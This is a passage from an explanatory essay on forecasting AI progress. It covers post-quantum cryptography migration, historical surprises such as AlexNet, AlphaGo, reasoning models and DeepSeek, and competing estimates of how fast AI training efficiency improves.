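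A margin of this kind would not have saved SIKE, whose largest version was broken in 21 hours. Using two schemes at once protects better against such a collapse, because an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend these hybrids during the transition, and the US budget office wants agencies to replace or retire systems that can support neither post-quantum nor hybrid cryptography. If each scheme had a 5% chance of an unexpected break over some period, and the breaks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. Two schemes that depend on the same mathematics would be broken together, so the second would add hardly any protection. For this reason, NIST has chosen schemes that rest on different mathematics. Most of its first standards rely on lattice problems, but one signature standard does not, and in 2025 NIST chose a backup encryption scheme based on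 error-correcting codes.

Planners also try to make algorithms easier to replace. With crypto-agility, programs encrypt their data through a separate layer of software, so a security team can change the algorithm there without rewriting every program. This speeds up the response to an unexpected advance in code-breaking but doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Those messages are the main reason to migrate early, since an adversary can store them now and read them once a large enough quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is to add the years that data must stay secret to the years that migration will take. If the sum is longer than the time until such a computer arrives, the organization is already late. An agency that needs ten years of secrecy and five years to migrate has to start 15 years before the computer arrives, and a lower estimate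 of the machine size required can suddenly shorten the time available by several years. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline is "too late. Way too late." A message sent with the old encryption on the last day of 2030 will still be secret ten years later only if nobody has built the machine by the end of 2040.

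## Sudden gains in machine learning: what was expected and what happened

Machine learning researchers seldom write down how long they expect a problem to take, and few of their forecasts are as precise as Rivest's. When a system suddenly succeeds, it usually uses more computation and more data as well as a better method. To assess each famous surprise, it therefore helps to know what anyone had predicted and how much of the gain came from the algorithm.

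### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, a program had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, the best program missed 28.2% of the photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, missed only 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra images. Every other entry that year missed at least a quarter.

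AlexNet's success went against the field's low opinion of neural networks, but nobody seems to have published a forecast of the contest's error rate to compare it with. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recalls a Princeton lecture and textbook from 2008 that made neural networks seem like a backwater. Hindsight can distort such memories, but the contest supports them, since the winners of 2010 and 2011 both used a rival method, support vector machines. Some researchers had seen signs of a change. Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto got surprisingly good results in speech recognition in 2009, and in 2011 a Swiss team's neural network beat human testers at recognizing traffic signs.

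AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement was equal to three years of earlier progress when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points over the next year. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken almost four years, so subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of about three.

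The trend was so short that it left almost no room for a discontinuity. At 2.4 points a year, an error of 25.8% reaches zero in under 11 years, so even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have fallen just short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires. If progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error, AlexNet would have needed an error of about 13%. The absence of a robust discontinuity therefore reflects the shortness of the record more than how abrupt AlexNet was.

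Most of the improvement came from scale. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that Yann LeCun had developed some 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits, and Understanding AI finds few structural differences between LeCun's network and AlexNet. The 1998 version of LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's creators trained it on over a million labeled photographs and used two Nvidia graphics processors, which made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. They also added some newer techniques, such as switching off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing the photographs.

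Those processors were a hardware overhang. Nvidia had designed them for video games, and in 2006 it released software called CUDA that let programmers use them for other calculations. Hardly anyone was interested at first, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. The photographs also became available slowly. Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, calculated that her students would need more than 18 years to label them. An online marketplace for small tasks cut that to two years.

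Like the transatlantic aeroplane, AlexNet arrived when several gradual trends had together crossed a threshold. The jump in accuracy was sudden, but it can't be converted into a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because the older methods might not have reached an error rate of 16.4% however much computation they used.

### AlphaGo

Go was the standard example of a game too hard for computers. In 1997, a program given a head start of 11 stones beat two of three trainee professionals, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. In October 2015 AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 with no head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

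This time, experts had predicted when a computer would beat a top Go player. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten more years. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that many others had expected it to take at least ten, and quotes the Go programmer David Fotland, who called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Demis Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

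Other people had made much better forecasts. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, Miles Brundage points out that nobody had properly surveyed experts on Go. About a year earlier, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, when a program would surpass all humans at Go, and Bowling said within five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and arrived at a date four years away, which was one year off. AlphaGo contradicted Coulom's recorded estimate, so it surprised one of the leading specialists in the field, but extending the trend as Yamashita did would have prepared him for it.

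How far AlphaGo departed from the trend depends on how one accounts for its hardware. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. DeepMind also tested smaller versions and rated them on the Elo scale. The weakest scored around 2,200 and the strongest nearly 3,170, a gap at which the stronger should win more than 99% of games. The Go program Crazy Stone, which used no graphics processors, scored about 1,930. With the least hardware, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was only about a fifth of the strongest version's lead.

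Hardware alone does not explain the other four-fifths, because Crazy Stone could not have used 280 graphics processors. As with the SAT solvers, much of the gain needed both the new program and the new machines. AlphaGo also had 15 to 20 people working on it, far more than its rivals had, and it learned from a large collection of human games. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength, and that nobody could say whether it was ahead at all after allowing for hardware, data and effort.

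His caution is consistent with *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which finds that computing power accounts for between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Rival Go programs were also improving fast. Facebook's had gained two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached an even higher rank in January 2016.

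A clearer gain from algorithms came in October 2017 but surprised people much less. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It played on four of Google's AI chips, while the older version had used 48. The hardware used during play therefore cannot explain the improvement, though training AlphaGo Zero still took an enormous amount of computation.

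DeepMind then generalized the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm. Some people consider this a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with the same system. AI Impacts replies in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has not investigated the claim, and asks whether anybody had put effort into that ability before. A large jump in an ability that nobody has been trying to improve may not be very significant.

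The main ideas behind AlphaGo took less time to have their effect than those behind AlexNet. In 2006, Coulom and others introduced the kind of tree search AlphaGo used, and researchers began to report strong results from deep networks in Go at the end of 2014. However, Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

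### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem many times, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Users can then get better answers by letting it write for longer.

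Writing out steps had already helped a model far exceed one careful forecast. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They predicted 12.7% for June 2022. That month Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, a level they had expected around 2025. Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text and wrote out its working. It scored 33.6% with one attempt at each problem, and making many attempts and taking the most common answer raised the score to 50.3%. The result is among the best-documented surprises in machine learning because the forecasters gave numbers and the test did not change.

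OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in preview in September 2024. It reported that o1 scored 74% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Later that autumn Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems on which the leading models scored under 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the hardest problems and thought AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. In December OpenAI reported about 25% for its next model, o3, though Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released version the following April. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Scores still rose quickly, but this does not refute Tao's forecast, because the set included easier problems than those he had judged.

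DeepSeek, a Chinese company, measured most clearly what reinforcement learning adds, because it published scores for the same model before and after. Its R1-Zero model's score on the Olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later put the cost of reinforcement learning and related training for the finished model, R1, at $294,000, about 5% of what it said it had spent on training the underlying model, so the improvement took little additional training compute.

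Some of the computation moved from training to use. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and an answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much computation. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, accuracy rises steadily each time the computation is multiplied, whether in reinforcement learning or in answering. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from these graphs in 2025 that raising accuracy on the exam from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation in answering, or about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. The method was a new way to turn computation into performance, but it required very large amounts of computation beyond the first few steps.

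Reasoning models were a sudden jump on some tasks but not others. They were a clear jump in competition mathematics, but for personal writing, people who compared answers for OpenAI did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. A broader measurement by the research organization METR looks more like a trend. In March 2025, METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace had increased in 2024. On this measure, reasoning models fit a steeper trend at least as well as a single jump.

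By 2026 the overall effect was still hard to isolate. Epoch AI's essay on software progress says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and favors better data as the explanation. But it adds that no published estimate of efficiency fully captures improvements made after the main training run.

There is also reason to expect the early pace to slow. A new method that starts out cheap can improve very quickly while spending on it catches up with the rest of the training budget, but after that its budget can grow only as fast as the total. At DeepSeek's prices, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have brought its cost to about half that of the underlying model, and another tenfold increase would have brought it to about five times that of the model. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described this situation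 as a temporary crossover point at which several companies could make good reasoning models.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, on 26 December 2024. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covered the official training run but, according to the report, not the earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded the price of buying the chips and the cost of staff. Amodei, citing reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of that generation, put their value at around $1 billion.

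The run itself was efficient mainly because V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The usual rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The size of the gain depends on the model chosen for comparison. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3, took about 11 times as many chip-hours to train and did no better on most tests. But Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design without experts, so the difference doesn't all reflect five months of progress. OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 6.4 times as much as V3. Before V3 existed, Ho and colleagues had estimated that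 the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which implies a gain of about 6.2 times over the 21 months between the two models. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true gain was larger than 6.4 times, but it does not look like a break with the trend.

Amodei reached a similar conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be somewhat worse than American models developed about a year earlier. Allowing another factor of two for V3's weaker performance, he argued that a model eight times cheaper to train would have been on trend. He had an interest in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for continued limits on chip exports to China. But his fourfold rate is within the range of two- to fivefold a year that Epoch AI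 infers from comparing GPT-3, released in 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two models took the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a test of general knowledge.

DeepSeek contradicted some expectations about how far China trailed in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said the United States was two or three years ahead of China. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, four months after o1's preview, with scores close to o1's in mathematics and coding. The surprise was how quickly a company outside the leading group had caught up. The model's design was less surprising, because Google researchers had published a large-scale mixture-of-experts language model in 2017 and DeepSeek had used most of V3's design in V2 in May 2024.

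Investors did not react until a month after the $5.6 million figure became public. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computation.

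Technology companies bought more computing hardware in 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centers rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter ending in January to $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February that it would invest about $75 billion that year, then raised the figure to $85 billion in July and to more than $90 billion in October. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

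Many commentators explained this with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If a task takes a fifth of the computation, total use falls only if people do fewer than five times as many tasks. Amodei thought developers would spend the savings on training better models. The figures are consistent with both explanations, but they don't prove that efficiency raised spending, because companies had already planned large increases. They do show that investors who sold Nvidia because they expected demand to fall that year were wrong.

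### TurboQuant

Google caused a smaller fall on 24 March 2026 by publishing a blog post about TurboQuant, a method for saving memory when running language models. A model keeps a record of its calculations about the earlier text, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every new token. TurboQuant stores the numbers in this cache with fewer bits. Google claims this cuts the memory needed to about one-sixth, according to Digital Today.

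The Next Web's *Google’s new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026) reports that Micron's shares fell 3% and SanDisk's 5.7% within hours. Quartz reports that SK Hynix lost 6% and Samsung nearly 5%.

Shrinking the cache sixfold reduces total memory use by a smaller factor, because the model itself also has to fit in memory. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes about 140 gigabytes in its usual format, and its cache takes about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With the smaller cache, the total would fall from 173 gigabytes to about 146, a reduction of 16%. If the same computer handled ten such conversations at once, the reduction would be nearly 60%. TurboQuant does not reduce the computation needed for training.

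Google's researchers had already posted their paper in April 2025, 11 months before the shares fell. It reported that storing each number in 3.5 bits instead of the usual 16 caused no loss of quality, and that 2.5 bits caused a slight loss. In early 2024, other researchers had published a method called KIVI that stored the cache in 2 bits per number. Many operators were already using 8 bits, so shrinking the cache to one-sixth of its 16-bit size would be a threefold gain for them.

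Outlook Respawn reports that the analyst Ben Barringer called TurboQuant "evolutionary, not revolutionary" and attributed the selling largely to investors taking profits. SK Hynix's shares had risen by more than 300% in a year, so a 6% fall erased only about 8% of that gain. Financial News (2026) cites experts who expected demand for AI to grow faster than TurboQuant could reduce the memory each model needs. It also cites some analysts who thought making AI cheaper to run would raise demand for memory chips.

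## Whether AI training efficiency grows by a few large gains or many small ones

Graphs of AI training efficiency show fairly steady improvement, though people tend to remember AI progress as a series of events, such as AlexNet's win in 2012. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 the best image-recognition network needed 1/44 as much training compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. They reported that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular.

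Only six networks define that curve, and its steps are uneven:

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

GoogLeNet alone accounts for almost 40% of the 44-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. No network in the comparison beat it until 2017. The size of the total gain depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the photographs as after the full 90, and counting only 62 would reduce the gain to 30-fold.

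Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, which extrapolates to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They call this a naive extrapolation, since nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their equation also assumes a constant yearly rate, so it would smooth out any jumps. When they let the rate change at a chosen year, only 2017 stood out, with much faster progress afterward. They also tried equations in which the benefit of extra computation changes over time, and these fitted the data about as well. The historical record alone therefore can't show whether the 22,000-fold gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

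### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach and colleagues studied this question with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well.

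The individual gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers before each stage of the network instead of after it. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. The choice of schedule for shrinking these adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

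The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 predicts that a model with all four would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with none, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When the comparison starts from an earlier type of network, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain is 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping old parts into a modern model one at a time therefore makes each new part look more important than it was.

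Some improvements were too hard to test in small models. Adding estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold. That still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of the missing factor could come from efficiency gains that grow with training compute. The experiments were far too small to show these gains at full size.

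The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory of what it has read, so it may lose early details by the end of a long passage. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps all the earlier tokens available. For each token, it calculates how relevant every earlier one is and combines information from the most relevant, a process called attention. It can also process all the tokens in a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish each step before starting the next.

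Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes. They measured the loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Part of the loss never disappears because text is partly unpredictable, and they set this part at 1.9. The rest fell with training compute C (in FLOP) as follows:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes about 14% of an LSTM's remaining loss but 19% of a Transformer's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. By these formulas, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. It would have been about 77 at the scale of typical training runs in 2017.

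This step was probably the most important in the history of language models, but at the eight-month halving time it equals only a little over four years of progress, which is too little to count as a discontinuity.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. For a developer with 100 times more compute, the two recommendations are as follows:

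| | Growth of model | Growth of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 10-fold | 10-fold |

OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about 20. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his test models and to parameters he left out of the count. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for Google's much larger PaLM. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake went uncorrected for two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

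Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Source of gain | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate, and two changes account for 88% of it.

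Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of all progress. Much of the disagreement probably comes from their equation, in which the Transformer has almost the same advantage at every scale. If the advantage actually grew with compute, that growth would have appeared in their results as progress over time, as if researchers had made further discoveries each year.

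### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose researchers invent a design that is ten times as efficient as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Nobody invents anything else for eight years, but training runs grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the old design | Gain over the new design of year 0 |
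|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^18 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10^19 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 10^20 | 40 | 1 |
| 6 | 10^21 | 80 | 1 |
| 8 | 10^22 | 160 | 1 |

Efficiency follows a smooth exponential trend of 41% a year when measured against the old design, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against the new one. Although both calculations are correct, only the second measures how much the last eight years of algorithm research helped a developer who already uses the new design.

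Real models behave in much the same way. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

A scale-dependent gain is therefore a level shift followed by a rate change that lasts only as long as training runs keep growing. If training runs had stopped growing in year 4 of the example, the gain over the old design would have stayed at 40-fold, so extrapolating the trend assumes that they keep growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that such gains can support either side of the debate over AI systems that improve their own software.

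Small experiments can also miss these inventions. In the example, the new design's advantage is only 1.25-fold at 10^15 FLOP, and at 10^14 FLOP it is worse than the old one, so a researcher with a small budget might reject it. A large company would also have gained far more from the invention than a small laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain at around 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would make in ten years by doubling every two years.

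### A long extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 3,360-fold total depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curves at a measured point, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

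The measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs may also be too large or too small. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published very little on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer passages, where an LSTM has to retain more information.

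The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in all of these calculations, so their large share is better supported than the total of 3,360.

The study stops at 2023 and covers only the main training run, so it leaves out reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. That would be another large step, although each answer also cost more.

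### Better data as the explanation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from better training data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of mathematics, code and artificial exam questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. He also notes that two companies that prepare training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

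Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, but he proposes a test in which old and new designs are each trained on both old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

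Multiplying those gains gives a 44-fold improvement. But the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 combination, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablation experiments, the separate gains did not fully multiply.

The result supports Millidge for small models since 2019, but it doesn't show that the Transformer was unimportant. The oldest recipe in the test, GPT-2's, already used one, so the experiment began after the largest step. The experiment also left out gains from better data, because Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and measured how well they predicted more of it. A collection full of exam-style questions helps a model pass exams more than it helps it predict ordinary text.

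Patel and Han expect better data to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose the text carefully, while a large one can learn from almost everything. Most of the data improvements they tested were better selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed archive. Patel and Han also warn that some design changes show their value only in large training runs, by preventing failures or making the runs possible.

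Some gains that appear to come from better data may come from more effective use of data. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, notes that later developers matched the smallest version of GPT-2 on a reasoning test with about a tenth as much training text. But OpenAI had probably repeated a small collection many times. He guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, would have saved only a factor of two to four.

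### When developers choose how much compute to use

Statistical studies can also be biased because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort an estimate like that of Ho and colleagues, whose equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year.

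Suppose two companies compete to release the best model. One has better algorithms and gets a slightly better model from far less data. A statistician who assumes that their algorithms are equally good will conclude that extra data is nearly useless, and will therefore credit algorithms, rather than data, for the large improvement in models over the years.

If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the statistician makes the opposite error, attributing too much progress to data and too little to algorithms. Whitfill simulated both cases with an assumed true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when better algorithms were moderately correlated with more data, and 93% when the correlation was reversed. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumptions.

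There is some evidence that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, the exponent for how fast loss falls with more data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so Whitfill's rough first estimate is that their rate might be about nine times too high. The compute needed for a given performance would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

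That would be an extreme correction, and the low exponent may have another cause. Ho and colleagues suggest that most of their models fall in a size range where the competing exponents are hard to tell apart. Still, Anson Ho acknowledges in his Epoch AI essay that Whitfill's argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher, not the developer, decides how much compute each algorithm gets. They have so far found lower rates of efficiency growth than the statistical studies. An upward bias in the statistical studies could explain the difference, but it could also arise if the largest gains appear only in training runs too expensive for outside researchers.

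### What the current estimates measure

Published rates of efficiency gain now run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, but they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Test scores of small models, including better data | 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
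| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, fitted to past models | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | Recent years | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

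Gundlach's figure of 1.6-fold a year comes from a public competition that began in 2024. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible, using the same text and eight Nvidia chips. He estimates a roughly 30-fold total gain and spreads it over the seven years since GPT-2. Over the two years of the competition alone, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year, so the rate depends heavily on the starting date.

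Nearly all of the improvement came from doing fewer calculations, and most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. None of the methods depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer did. Efficiency can therefore grow through many small gains while the basic design stays the same, even if the largest gains come from changing the design. Some of the small gains may be worthless at other model sizes, because competitors can tune a method to one size.

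*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other end of the table. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. The median trend was a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

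These rates describe how quickly other developers can match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. For example, those developers can train on the outputs of a better model, as with DistilBERT. Trends based on a few models can also give absurd results. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute for similar performance. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise more than 200 million-fold in a year.

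Anson Ho intends his guess of tenfold a year to include improvements made after the main training run, such as reasoning, but he has doubts about such high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies that training became nearly a million times more efficient between them, although both are Transformers. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains help explain such a large increase, but isn't sure they are enough.

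The catch-up rates are a good starting point for forecasting when smaller companies will match today's best models, but they are too high for forecasting progress in the best models themselves. The low rates from small experiments are probably underestimates, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and gains that appear only at large scale.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who can see his company's unpublished work, wrote in a 2025 essay on DeepSeek that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. About 13 gains of 1.2-fold compound to a tenfold gain, so small improvements could still supply most of the progress if companies find enough of them.

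Byrnes doubts the total gain is as large as Amodei's estimate of fourfold a year implies. He thinks better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since the Transformer arrived, or about 30% a year, though he says he has no experience training language models. He suspects companies count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, it may use them less efficiently until its engineers fix the connections between them. Counting both the extra chips and the fix as progress would exaggerate the increase in effective compute.

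As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to show that his account was plausible, and did not measure them separately.

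## How to put sudden gains into a forecast

Forecasters have to estimate dates from these disputed rates. In her 2020 Bio Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a project could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She assumed that better algorithms would keep halving the training compute such a model needs at a steady rate.

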